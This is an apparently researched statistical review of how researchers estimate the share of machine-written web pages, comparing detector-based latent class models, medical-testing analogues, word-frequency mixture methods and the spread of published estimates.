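Visokay and colleagues got some evidence from the web pages themselves by running two unrelated detectors on every English page and comparing their flags. If both detectors worked as well as they did on RAID, they would flag many of the same recent pages. The results instead implied that Binoculars flags machine-written web pages hardly more often than human-written ones, although it had caught 72.7% of the machine text in RAID. Either its performance on RAID doesn't carry over to the web at all, or the statistical model is attributing the disagreement to the wrong detector. Either possibility is a problem for a study that takes Open Pangram's sensitivity from similar collections.

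Measuring the miss rate directly would require a random sample of real web pages known to be machine-written. If a detector misses about 20% of such pages, a sample of 700 from unrelated sites would be enough to measure the rate to within three percentage points.

Publishers' disclosures are the easiest source to collect, but the audit of American newspapers found that papers rarely disclose their use of AI. Those that do may edit more carefully, which would make their pages harder to detect than average. It's also unclear from a label such as "produced with the help of AI" whether a model wrote the article or only corrected its spelling.

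Researchers could measure the miss rate better with production logs from a company that sells website software with a built-in writing tool. The company could record which passages the tool wrote and how much customers changed them before publication. It could then run a detector on a random sample of the pages containing those passages and publish only the number of misses, without naming any customers. AITDNA has this kind of record for essays, but none of the web studies has used one for published pages. The result would describe only one company's customers, so researchers would need logs from several companies.

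Watermarks could identify machine text with only the cooperation of the model's developer. A text watermark is usually a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice but a matching program can find. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Claude now adds one to the text it generates. If Claude's developer, Anthropic, let researchers check archived pages for the watermark, they could count how many watermarked pages a detector misses. This would cover only one developer's models and only text generated since the watermark began. Heavy editing can also weaken a watermark, so pages that still carry it would probably be easier to detect than machine-generated pages that have lost it.

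Another option is to use provenance records, which are signed data attached to a file that state which program produced it. They suit images better than web text, because a person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a website's editor copies the words without the record. For the records to work on web text, publishing software would have to copy them to the finished page, and crawlers would have to store them.

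## Can sampling error and detector error be handled in one estimate?

The Rogan-Gladen formula takes a detector's error rates as fixed inputs. A latent class model instead estimates them together with the share of machine-generated pages. It treats whether a person or a machine wrote each page as unknown, and the detectors' verdicts as imperfect evidence of which did. One interval can then cover both sampling error and uncertainty about the detectors' error rates.

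Visokay and colleagues used such a model to estimate that 23.6% of crawlable pages contained machine text in August 2026. They corrected for error more thoroughly than the other web studies did, but their 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, is much narrower than the evidence about the detectors justifies.

### Medical tests without a sure answer

Doctors often have several tests for a disease but no certain way to find out who has it. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed that researchers can still estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests if they give both to people from two populations and the disease is more common in one than in the other. Their example was two skin tests for tuberculosis, used in a school district in the southern United States and in a Missouri sanatorium.

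| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 | 555 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 | 1,322 |

Each row has three independent numbers, because the fourth follows from the total. The two rows together give six numbers for six unknowns: a false positive rate and a miss rate for each test, and the infected share of each population. Almost nobody in the school district had tuberculosis, so the nine people positive only on the Tine test were mostly false positives. Most sanatorium patients had it, so the 31 positive only on the Mantoux test were mostly infected people the Tine test missed.

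Hui and Walter solved for all six unknowns and estimated that 2.7% of people in the district and 71.7% in the sanatorium were infected. They estimated miss rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test. In 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the miss rates were 3.0% and 3.3%, respectively.

The method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. It also assumes that the tests' errors are independent among people with the same true status, so if two tests each miss 3% of infections, they will both miss only about 0.1% of them. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for their own example, which used two skin tests. The equations also have a second solution, in which the infected and the healthy are swapped and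 both tests are nearly always wrong. Researchers rule it out by assuming that the tests do better than chance.

On the web, the control crawls play the part of the school district and recent crawls that of the sanatorium.

With only one population, two tests supply three numbers, too few to determine five unknowns. In *Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests*, Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal (1995) therefore gave each unknown a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what researchers believe before seeing the data. Combining the priors with the data gives a posterior distribution, and the middle 95% of it is a 95% credible interval.

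They applied this to 162 Cambodian refugees in Montreal. Of these, 24.7% tested positive for an intestinal parasite on a stool examination and 77.2% on a blood test. Experts believed that the stool examination caught only 5% to 45% of infections. Using that range and similar priors for the other error rates, they estimated from both tests that 76% of the refugees were infected, with an interval from 52% to 91%.

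Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, showed how much such an interval can depend on the priors. They reanalysed a survey from April 2020 in which 50 of 3,330 residents of a Californian county (1.5%) tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. Thirteen studies had measured the test's specificity, but only three had measured its sensitivity. When the model allowed sensitivity to vary widely from study to study, the interval for the infected share ran from 0% to 16%. The upper end is possible only if the test missed about nine infections in ten, and three studies were too few to rule that out. A prior that allowed less variation between studies narrowed the interval to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

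### Two detectors and a hidden author

Visokay and colleagues scored English and bilingual pages with Open Pangram and Binoculars. Let π be the machine-written share, *s* a detector's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. If the detectors' errors are independent, the share of pages that both detectors flag is

$$P(\text{both flag}) = \pi\, s_1 s_2 + (1-\pi)\, f_1 f_2$$

The other three outcomes have similar formulas, with 1 − *s* or 1 − *f* replacing *s* or *f* for each detector that doesn't flag the page. Suppose machines wrote 25% of pages. Detector A flags 70% of the machine-written pages and wrongly flags 4% of the human-written ones, while detector B flags 50% and 3%, respectively.

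| Verdicts | Machine-written | Human-written | All pages | Chance that such a page is machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 8.75% | 0.09% | 8.84% | 99% |
| Only A flags | 8.75% | 2.91% | 11.66% | 75% |
| Only B flags | 3.75% | 2.16% | 5.91% | 63% |
| Neither flags | 3.75% | 69.84% | 73.59% | 5% |

Researchers see only the "All pages" column, and they use the model to find shares and error rates that would produce it, without determining who wrote any particular page. Many combinations would fit this column, so the estimate also depends on the control crawls and the benchmarks. For pages with no English, Visokay and colleagues ran only Open Pangram, so there is only one flagged share to fit.

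### The share in each cell

The model sorts pages into cells by language, length, centrality and type of domain. There are 432 possible combinations, of which 394 occur in the sample. Every cell has its own machine-written share in every crawl, but the model ties the shares together:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{c,k}}{1-\pi_{c,k}} = \mu + \alpha_{\text{language}} + \alpha_{\text{length}} + \alpha_{\text{centrality}} + \alpha_{\text{domain}} + \tau_{c,k}$$

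Here *c* is the cell and *k* the crawl. The left side is the log-odds of the share, which keeps the share between 0 and 100% when effects are added. If one cell has a share of 30%, another cell whose effects sum to one unit less has a share of about 14%. The last term, τ, describes change over time as a smooth curve common to all cells plus a separate slope for each language group, centrality group and domain type.

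Because cells share these effects, the model can estimate a cell with few sampled pages, such as short bilingual pages on .gov domains, partly from cells that resemble it. However, the resemblance is an assumption. In the main version, for example, a .org domain multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the page is in English or Japanese.

### What the model learns about the detectors

The false positive rate has a similar formula, with effects for language, length, centrality and domain type. Nearly all the evidence for this rate comes from the control crawls. The model allows for some machine text in those crawls. In the first crawl, the prior for its share of long English pages on .com domains is centred on 1% and allows anything from about 0.1% to 7%, so the model can attribute some of the early flags to real machine text.

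The model estimates sensitivity from the benchmarks. It assumes that sensitivity varies between benchmarks around a common value, as Gelman and Carpenter assumed for their medical studies, so disagreement between benchmarks adds uncertainty. For non-English text there is only one collection, which the model treats as a random sample of the relevant text, so it allows the least uncertainty where the evidence is poorest. The collection's 2,782 machine texts would give Open Pangram's sensitivity of 36.3% a margin of error of just 1.8 points, even though the collection lacks most of the languages concerned.

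Both error rates can then shift once, after the control period ends:

$$\log\frac{s_{\text{after}}}{1-s_{\text{after}}} = \log\frac{s_{\text{before}}}{1-s_{\text{before}}} + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim N(0,\, 0.25^2)$$

The prior for δ assigns low probability to large shifts. For a starting sensitivity of 72.5%, it gives a 95% chance that the later value lies between 62% and 81%. The prior for specificity is twice as wide and allows a false positive rate of 4.5% to move to between about 2% and 11%.

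### Reweighting to the whole crawl

Because the sample is deliberately lopsided, the last step is poststratification, which replaces the sample's mix of cells with the crawl's:

$$\bar{\pi}_k = \frac{\sum_c N_{c,k}\,\pi_{c,k}}{\sum_c N_{c,k}}$$

*N* is the number of eligible pages in the cell. Visokay and colleagues counted these pages exactly for the three most central groups of domains and estimated *N* from a separate sample for the others.

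An invented crawl with two cells shows the whole calculation.

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 400 million | 600 million |
| Pages in the sample | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagged share | 33% | 7% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% |
| Sensitivity | 75% | 41% |
| Corrected share | 40% | 15% |

The detector flags 27.8% of the sample. Correcting each cell for detector error gives a machine-generated share of 40% for English pages and 15% for the rest. Averaging these over the sample gives 35%, which is too high because English pages make up four-fifths of the sample but only two-fifths of the crawl. Weighting by pages in the crawl gives the right answer, 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 15% = 25%.

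To get an interval, a program draws thousands of combinations of all the unknowns, favouring those that fit the data and the priors well, and repeats the weighted sum for each. If the sensitivity for other languages is 31% in one draw instead of 41%, that cell's share becomes 20% and the total becomes 28%. Visokay and colleagues made 8,000 draws and took the middle 95% of the totals as their interval.

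### The estimates for August 2026

Poststratification can also show whether two groups differ only because they contain different kinds of pages. The last column below gives every group the same mix of the other characteristics, which hardly changes the gaps between groups.

| Pages | Machine-written share | 95% interval | Share with a common mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eligible pages | 23.6% | 22.9–24.4% | |
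| English only | 32.8% | 32.2–33.4% | 32.5% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 19.3–21.0% | 21.4% |
| No English | 17.0% | 15.4–18.4% | 16.8% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% | 11.2–11.9% | 11.1% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% | 26.5–28.4% | 26.7% |
| .com domains | 29.5% | 28.7–30.2% | 26.4% |

On .edu and .gov domains the share was about 6%. Adjusting to a common mix of language, length and centrality raises it to 7.0% and 7.5%, but those figures are mostly extrapolation, because the combinations that occur on .gov domains cover only 22.5% of the common mix, and those on .edu domains cover 16.6%.

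The overall share of machine text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. The two least central groups hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the rise since December 2021. Nearly all of their 17.1-point contribution comes from more machine text within each group, with only 1.4 points coming from growth in the groups.

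All of these are standing shares, and a standing share can rise by 8.1 points in a year only if the new pages contain far more machine text than the existing ones. If a fifth of the pages in August 2026 were new and the rest had the previous year's share of about 15.5%, the new pages would need a share of about 56%. That figure would be lower if a model had since rewritten some of the old pages.

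### When detectors miss the same pages

Open Pangram and Binoculars make nearly independent errors on human text. Both flagged the same 5,278 of the 1.77 million English and bilingual control pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

The assumption that the two detectors make errors independently fails on machine text. The correlation between their flags is 0.27 on RAID, 0.18 on the co-written texts of AITDNA and 0.48 on the English part of the multilingual collection. If the errors on RAID were independent, both detectors would miss 7.6% of the machine texts, but the reported counts imply that both missed 13.1%.

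A model that assumes independence therefore underestimates how many machine pages both detectors miss, so its estimate of the machine share is too low. Suppose the detectors worked on the web as they do on RAID, and researchers estimated the share from pages that at least one of them flagged. They would assume that the pair catches 92.4% of machine text when it catches 86.9%, and would estimate a true share of 25% as 23.5%. Visokay and colleagues expect a limited effect, because Open Pangram supplies most of the information, but they didn't measure it.

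In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated this mistake with five medical tests. Wrongly assuming that the tests were independent biased the estimated error rates, and the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The remedy is to give every subject a hidden level of difficulty that affects several tests at once. For a web page, difficulty might reflect how much a person had edited a language model's draft. Keddie and colleagues found that including this difficulty reduces precision only slightly even when the tests are independent, and they recommend it as a precaution. Visokay and colleagues leave it for future work.

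They kept Pangram 4 out of the model because its flags on RAID have a correlation of 0.43 with Open Pangram's. Including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice and made the interval even narrower.

### One detector does most of the work

Binoculars flagged about 80% of the machine texts that Open Pangram flagged on RAID, but only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the most recent web sample. The model's estimate of Binoculars' sensitivity in the control period is therefore 4.6%, about the same as its false positive rate. With the shift after 2021, the estimate rises to about 18%, still far below the 36% to 73% that Binoculars reached on benchmarks.

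On recent pages Binoculars is therefore a little better than chance, but not accurate enough to check Open Pangram independently. For most purposes the model has one detector, so it depends on the control crawls, the benchmarks and the priors, and can't rely on comparing two tests as Hui and Walter's method does.

### Sensitivity and share can trade places

With one detector, the flagged share *p* on recent pages satisfies

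$$p - f = \pi\,(s - f)$$

Even if researchers know *f* exactly, they can estimate only the product on the right from the flags. If *p* − *f* is 21%, the true share is 30% when *s* − *f* is 0.70 and 25% when it is 0.84. Sampling more pages makes the estimate of the product more precise but doesn't separate the two factors. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph note the same problem in medicine in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, where even an infinite sample sometimes can't give a precise estimate.

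Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that only the prior separates a shift in sensitivity from a change in the machine-generated share. Yet the fitted shifts are about three to six times as large as the prior's standard deviation, which is 0.25 on the log-odds scale. Open Pangram's sensitivity shifts by −0.90 for English and bilingual pages and by +0.78 for the others, and that of Binoculars shifts by +1.54. These large shifts probably result from other parts of the model, such as the smooth curve over time or the rule that one shift applies to every cell in a language group. They suggest that the benchmarks, the web pages and the model's structure are inconsistent with one another.

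The fitted sensitivities are more surprising, because they are far above the combined 72.5% from the benchmarks that the model uses. Visokay and colleagues report that Open Pangram's sensitivity minus its false positive rate reaches 0.97 in some English or bilingual cells in the control period, so its sensitivity there must be at least 97%. The shift of −0.90 lowers that to about 93%. The English estimate therefore corrects for misses much less than the benchmarks would imply. This is probably because the benchmarks disagree so widely, from 66% to 100%, that they constrain the model only weakly. The three sensitivity studies in the antibody survey also left sensitivity poorly constrained.

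For pages with no English, the same arithmetic gives a fitted sensitivity of about 56%, compared with 36.3% on the benchmark. The next table shows what the published shares would be if the sensitivities matched the benchmark and the false positive rates stayed roughly the same.

| | Published share | Share with benchmark sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | About 42% |
| No English | 17.0% | About 26% |
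| All eligible pages | 23.6% | About 33% |

The higher estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, because Open Pangram may well catch more machine text on ordinary web pages than on RAID, whose texts come mostly from older models. But nobody has tested it on recent web pages of known authorship, and using the benchmark sensitivities instead of the fitted ones for both language groups changes the headline estimate by about nine percentage points, six times the width of the published interval.

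### Machine text in 2019

Another discrepancy suggests that the published share is too high. The model estimates that 0.8% to 4.9% of pages already contained machine text in 2019, depending on centrality, and that about 1.9% of pages overall did in December 2021. But Pangram 4 flagged only 0.01% of the control pages it checked.

The difference arises because the model attributes some of Open Pangram's early flags to real machine text. If those flags are errors, as the Pangram 4 check suggests, the model's false positive rates are too low and its later shares too high. Suppose the true share in December 2021 was zero and the model mistook a fraction ε of human pages for machine text, then and later. The corrected share for August 2026 is

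$$\frac{0.236 - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon} = \frac{0.236 - 0.019}{0.981} \approx 22.1\%$$

This is below the published interval. Pangram 4 may itself miss text from the oldest language models, but few people were publishing such text in 2019, so a share of several percent is hard to believe.

### How far the headline moves

Visokay and colleagues refitted the model in 16 other ways and compared the fits using WAIC, a score that falls as predictions become more accurate and rises with model complexity, so lower is better. The table gives the main alternatives.

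| Version of the model | Share in August 2026 | 95% interval | WAIC compared with the published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 23.6% | 22.9–24.4% | 0 |
| Effects of language, centrality and domain type can interact | 23.9% | 23.0–25.3% | −1,662 |
| More flexible curve over time | 22.5% | 21.8–23.2% | −330 |
| Both detectors must do at least as well as chance | 22.6% | 21.9–23.3% | +544 |
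| Simpler false positive rates | 22.9% | 22.2–23.6% | +2,380 |
| Simpler false positive rates, larger sensitivity shifts allowed | 22.3% | 21.6–23.0% | +2,355 |
| Simpler false positive rates, only small sensitivity shifts allowed | 24.2% | 23.6–24.9% | +2,470 |
| Simpler false positive rates, no shift after 2021 | 27.7% | 27.1–28.3% | +8,180 |
| Share can't change over time | 5.2% | 5.1–5.4% | +72,639 |

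Readers can safely ignore the last version. In it, the whole rise in flags has to come from changes in the detectors, and Open Pangram comes out worse than chance on English pages. The version without a shift also fits badly, but its estimate of 27.7% shows how much the correction depends on letting the error rates change.

The published model and the 14 remaining alternatives give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. Four of the estimates fall below the published interval. Together, the intervals of all 15 versions run from 21.6% to 25.3%. That range is 3.7 points wide, about two and a half times the width of the published interval, and it doesn't include uncertainty about the assumptions that all the versions share. Two alternatives fit better than the published model, one with a higher estimate and the other with a lower one.

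The estimates for some of the smaller groups change more. Allowing interactions raises the .net share from 20.4% to 24.8%. The share for pages with no English ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across the 15 fits, while the English-only share stays between 32.2% and 33.6%.

All 15 fits let the detectors' error rates change only once, after 2021. The team also ran a pilot that let the false positive rate drift freely, which gave 9% to 22%. Its WAIC differed from the single-shift version's by about 22, too little to choose between them. Visokay and colleagues therefore describe the level at the end of the series as conditional on a single change in specificity, and the published interval doesn't include the uncertainty about that assumption.

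### Is 1.5 points a believable width?

The interval covers sampling error and the uncertainty about the detector's error rates that remains if the model is right. It probably understates the sampling error, because the model treats pages from the same domain as independent. The sample contains about ten pages per domain over the whole period, and the smooth curve over time combines evidence from neighbouring crawls. Several captures from one site can therefore count as separate evidence about the same month, although one owner may have produced them all in the same way.

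This is a minor problem compared with detector error. The published interval shows how uncertain the share is if the detectors' error rates behave as the model assumes. An estimate of the actual share of machine-generated text on the crawlable web needs a range several times as wide. A percentage in the low twenties is consistent with the model's own alternatives and the correction for 2019, the benchmark sensitivities imply about a third, and the share could be below 20% if the false positive rate drifts freely.

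The estimated differences between groups are more reliable than the estimated overall share. In all 15 fits, the share of machine text rises steadily from the most central domains to the least central, and it is at least 14.6 percentage points higher on English-only pages than on pages with no English. The fits all assume that sensitivity is the same at every level of centrality. But for a difference in sensitivity alone to produce the gap between 11.6% and 27.5%, Open Pangram would have to catch machine text on the most central domains less than half as often as on the least central ones.

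## Can the share be estimated without judging each page?

Researchers can estimate the share of machine text in a collection without knowing which pages are machine-written. Language models use some words far more often than people do, so those words become more common as the share of machine text rises. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used this to study peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess papers submitted to a conference. In reviews for the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, a sentence was about 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as in earlier reviews, and about 10 times as likely to contain "commendable". Finding either word in a single review is weak evidence that a machine wrote it, but word frequencies across thousands of reviews give a usable estimate of the share.

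### The mixture method

The method needs two word distributions: *P* for text that people wrote and *Q* for text that a model wrote. It treats the collection as a mixture of the two, in which α is the machine-written share:

$$(1-\alpha)P + \alpha Q$$

Liang and colleagues count only adjectives, and record whether each one occurs in a sentence. If a fraction *p*ₜ of human sentences contain the adjective *t*, the probability of a sentence *x* under *P* is

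$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p_t \prod_{t \notin x} (1 - p_t)$$

*Q*(*x*) has the same form, with the fractions for machine text. The estimate is the α that makes the observed sentences most likely, which is the one that maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_i \log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose there is only one marker word, which occurs in 1% of human sentences and 11% of machine sentences. In a collection of 10,000 sentences, 300 contain it.

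| α | Sentences expected to contain the word | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | −1,479 |
| 10% | 200 | −1,370 |
| 20% | 300 | −1,347 |
| 30% | 400 | −1,362 |
| 40% | 500 | −1,396 |

The likelihood is highest at a machine-written share of 20%. With one word, this is the Rogan-Gladen formula, with the word as a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 11%: (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.11 − 0.01) = 0.20. The word misses 89% of machine-written sentences, so it would be a very poor detector for single sentences. But over 10,000 sentences the margin of error is only about 3.3 percentage points, and using many words at once narrows it further.

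### Tests on known mixtures

For *P*, Liang and colleagues used ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022. For *Q*, they gave GPT-4 the conference's instructions to reviewers and had it review papers. To test the method, they mixed other human reviews from before ChatGPT with machine-written ones in known proportions and checked whether it recovered those proportions. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same test on other kinds of public writing.

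| Collection | True share 0% | True share 10% | True share 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR reviews | 1.6% | 10.5% | 23.3% |
| Reviews for CoRL, a robotics conference | 2.4% | 10.9% | 23.2% |
| Complaints about financial companies | 1.8% | 12.2% | 26.5% |
| United Nations press releases | 2.5% | 13.1% | 27.5% |

These errors are small, but the same procedure generated the machine text in the mixtures and the text used to build *Q*. When Liang and colleagues changed the prompt for the test reviews, they estimated a true share of 25% as 21.1% to 23.2%. They tested no shares above 25%, and some published estimates for the web are higher.

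The results for real reviews give a better idea of the uncertainty. Liang and colleagues repeated their analysis with adverbs and with verbs. The table compares a test mixture with the actual 2023 reviews for EMNLP, a language-processing conference.

| Words counted | ICLR test, true share 17.5% | EMNLP reviews, true share unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Adverbs | 14.0% | 11.7% |
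| Verbs | 18.2% | 20.6% |

The three estimates for EMNLP span about nine points, twice the spread in the test, although each has a stated margin of about half a point. Reviewers may have used ChatGPT in ways that the GPT-4 reviews didn't imitate. EMNLP reviewers may also have had different habits before ChatGPT, but Liang and colleagues had no earlier EMNLP reviews to check.

### Reviews, papers and press releases

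In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 1.1 million papers. They had a model reduce each human-written paragraph to an outline and then write a new paragraph from it, because a model asked to write a paper from its title would invent results. They also switched from adjectives to the full vocabulary. The table gives the main estimates from the three studies.

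| Text | Date | Estimated share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP reviews | 2023 | 16.9% |
| ICLR reviews | 2024 meeting | 10.6% |
| Reviews for *Nature* and related journals | 2023 | 1.6% |
| Computer science abstracts | September 2024 | 22.5% |
| Mathematics abstracts | September 2024 | 7.7% |
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% |
| Complaints about financial companies | August 2024 | 17.7% |
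| United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% |

All these figures include false positives. The method gave 1.0% for the *Nature* journals' reviews from before ChatGPT, so their 1.6% is not evidence of machine text. Correcting the grammar of human text with ChatGPT raised the estimates only slightly, so they mostly measure heavier use than grammar correction.

In the press releases and complaints, the estimated share rose steeply in 2023 and then levelled off. Liang and colleagues suggest that adoption may have stalled, or that newer models may write more like people. They built *Q* with GPT-3.5, and the estimates for press releases were slightly higher when they rebuilt it with a GPT-4 model from August 2024. Estimates that rely on an old *Q* could therefore level off while the real share is still rising.

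The newest estimates are much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimate that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 had some help from a language model. They studied open-access biomedical papers without generating any machine text. They projected each marker word's frequency from its trend between 2018 and 2022 and compared it with the observed frequency. The word "these" was projected to occur in 33% of abstracts but occurred in 50%. Even if every machine-assisted abstract contained "these", at least (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 25% of abstracts must have had such help.

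That is the earlier floor formula, which assumes no misses. Holzwarth and colleagues raise the floor by counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a group. They try groups of different sizes, discard unstable results and report the highest remaining floor as their estimate. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, an earlier study by members of the same team, used only the gap between observed and expected frequencies and found that at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts had gone through a language model. The new method gives 31% for that year, though for a different selection of abstracts.

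In simulations, the new method came within two percentage points of the true share, but Holzwarth and colleagues supplied it with the correct human word frequencies. For real papers, those frequencies have to be projected three years ahead, and a small error in the projection changes the estimate a great deal. For one group of words, the share of papers containing at least one of them rose from 83% in 2022 to 95% in 2025, which led to an estimate of 68%. If 90% of human-written papers had contained at least one of those words by 2025, the estimate would be (0.95 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90) = 50%.

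The 89% and the 22.5% for computer science abstracts also measure different things. Holzwarth and colleagues count a paper if a model helped with any part of it, while Liang and colleagues estimate the share of sentences. If 89% of authors used a model for a quarter of their sentences, the share of sentences would be about 22%.

### Quantification

In machine learning, estimating how much of a collection belongs to each class is called quantification. The simplest method, "classify and count", uses the share of pages the detector flags as the estimate. The "adjusted count" method corrects that share for the detector's two error rates, using the same formula as Rogan-Gladen.

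Both methods reduce each page to a yes or a no. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the classifier's full score instead. Suppose researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and machine texts, and it gives each page a probability *s* of being machine-written. That probability is too high for a collection with less machine text. If the current guess for the machine-written share is π, the adjusted probability is

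$$s' = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

The average of *s*′ over all pages becomes the new guess for π, and the two steps repeat until the guess stops changing. This is an example of expectation-maximisation, a general way of finding the most likely value when part of the data (here, who wrote each page) is hidden.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 pages score 0.9 and the other 700 score 0.2. Starting from π = 50%, the next three estimates are 41%, 36% and 34%, and they settle at about 31%. The mixture method would give the same answer if its *P* and *Q* implied the same odds for each page, because both methods find the share that makes the collection most likely. The scores have to be real probabilities, so researchers would have to convert EditLens scores first.

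The adjusted count, expectation-maximisation and the mixture method all assume that the texts within each class, human-written or machine-generated, look the same in the test data as in the target collection, and that only the proportions of the two classes may differ. The adjusted count needs only the two error rates to be the same in both, while the other two methods need the whole distribution of scores or words within each class to be the same.

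Liang and colleagues report that their mixture method had a maximum error of 2.4 points on reviews from other conferences, compared with 11.2 points for the best classifier they tried. This comparison is less favourable to the mixture method than it looks. Liang's dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, describes a similar test on scientific papers in which the classifier's estimate was the unadjusted share of sentences it flagged. If the team did the same for the reviews, an adjusted count could have removed much of the classifier's error. Adjustment couldn't have helped RADAR or DetectGPT, two detectors whose estimates hardly changed with the true share.

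Classifiers can also be more accurate on individual texts. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of research grants in Japan, reports that a trained classifier sorted 99.7% of test texts correctly, compared with 93.2% for the word-distribution method. The mixture method's clearest advantage is how little computation it needs. Liang and colleagues calculate that it uses less than a ten-millionth as much as leading detectors, so researchers could run it on an entire crawl.

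### Word and punctuation counts on the web

Bestvater and colleagues counted four features of machine prose on Common Crawl pages dated after ChatGPT's release. One was "negative parallelism", their name for sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y". Another was the use of words from a list that includes "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", but also ordinary words such as "key" and "essential".

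| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| Listed words | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Negative parallelism | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

All four features became more common, which supports the finding that machine text has spread, and the counts don't depend on any detector. But they can't confirm that 35% of these pages are machine-written without knowing how often each feature occurs in human and in machine text on the web. If the early 2023 figure for the listed words were the human rate, the share of machine text in early 2026 would be 37% if those words occurred 50 times per 10,000 words in machine text, and 16% if they occurred 100 times. The early 2023 figure is also a poor baseline, because it already includes some machine text and probably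 comes from few pages.

The features also give different timings for the spread of machine text. If people and models each used these features at fixed rates, the listed words would imply that it stopped in early 2024, while the em dashes would imply that it hardly began before 2025. At least one of those rates must have changed. Newer models may use more em dashes and fewer of the listed words, people may have changed their habits, or the mix of pages may have shifted.

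### Why the open web is harder

Peer reviews suit the mixture method unusually well. Reviewers for one conference answer the same questions every year, so earlier reviews provide *P*, and researchers can give a model the same questions to produce *Q*. The web, however, has recipes, product pages, legal notices and forum threads, each with its own vocabulary, and nobody has matching human and machine collections for every kind.

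Old archived pages can supply human text, but only if they match the new pages in subject and genre. For example, a marker word such as "vibrant" might occur in 6% of human sentences on travel pages and 1% on other pages. If travel pages supply 10% of the sentences, the overall human rate is 1.5%. If they later supply 30%, the rate rises to 2.5%. If the word occurs in 11.5% of machine-written sentences, the estimated machine-written share of the new text would be 10%, even if people wrote all of it.

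This happens even within science. Alpha, the adjective-based method that Elazar and Antoniak used, had a much higher false positive rate on old review papers than on other old papers. Liang and colleagues avoid some of this error by fitting a separate model for each press-release service and job category. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) builds separate distributions for each combination of country and academic field, to measure how much the estimates differ from those based on one pooled set. Other papers reuse distributions across genres. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies distributions built from computer science abstracts to peer reviews as well as papers, although reviewers use many words that rarely appear in abstracts.

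Machine text on the web also comes from many models and prompts, so *Beyond Via* (2026) replaces the single *Q* with a separate component for each combination of model and prompt. Suppose model A uses a word 10 times as often as people do, model B uses it twice as often, and the word is now 1.9 times as common as before. Model A could have written 10% of the text (0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9), or model B could have written 90% of it (0.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9). Counting more words helps to distinguish these explanations, but only if researchers know how often each model uses those words under the prompts that publishers use.

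The choice of prompts and models affects the estimate even within a single genre. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated machine shares of 35% and 18%.

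## Why do published estimates run from a tenth to a half?

The estimates differ mostly because researchers count different pages. Detector error explains less of the spread, and only one study in the table corrects for it.

| Study | Date | Population and unit | Detector | What counts as machine text | Correction | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | All English pages in a crawl | Open Pangram | Generated or edited | None | 10% |
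| Bestvater and colleagues | July 2026 | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | Generated or edited | None | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | First half of 2025 | New English pages, one per host | Pangram v3 | Generated or assisted | None | 35% |
| Graphite | January to March 2026 | New English articles | Pangram, Copyleaks, GPTZero | Most of the article | None | 49.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | August 2026 | All pages with 500 characters of text | Open Pangram, Binoculars | Generated or edited | Both error rates | 23.6% (22.9–24.4%) |
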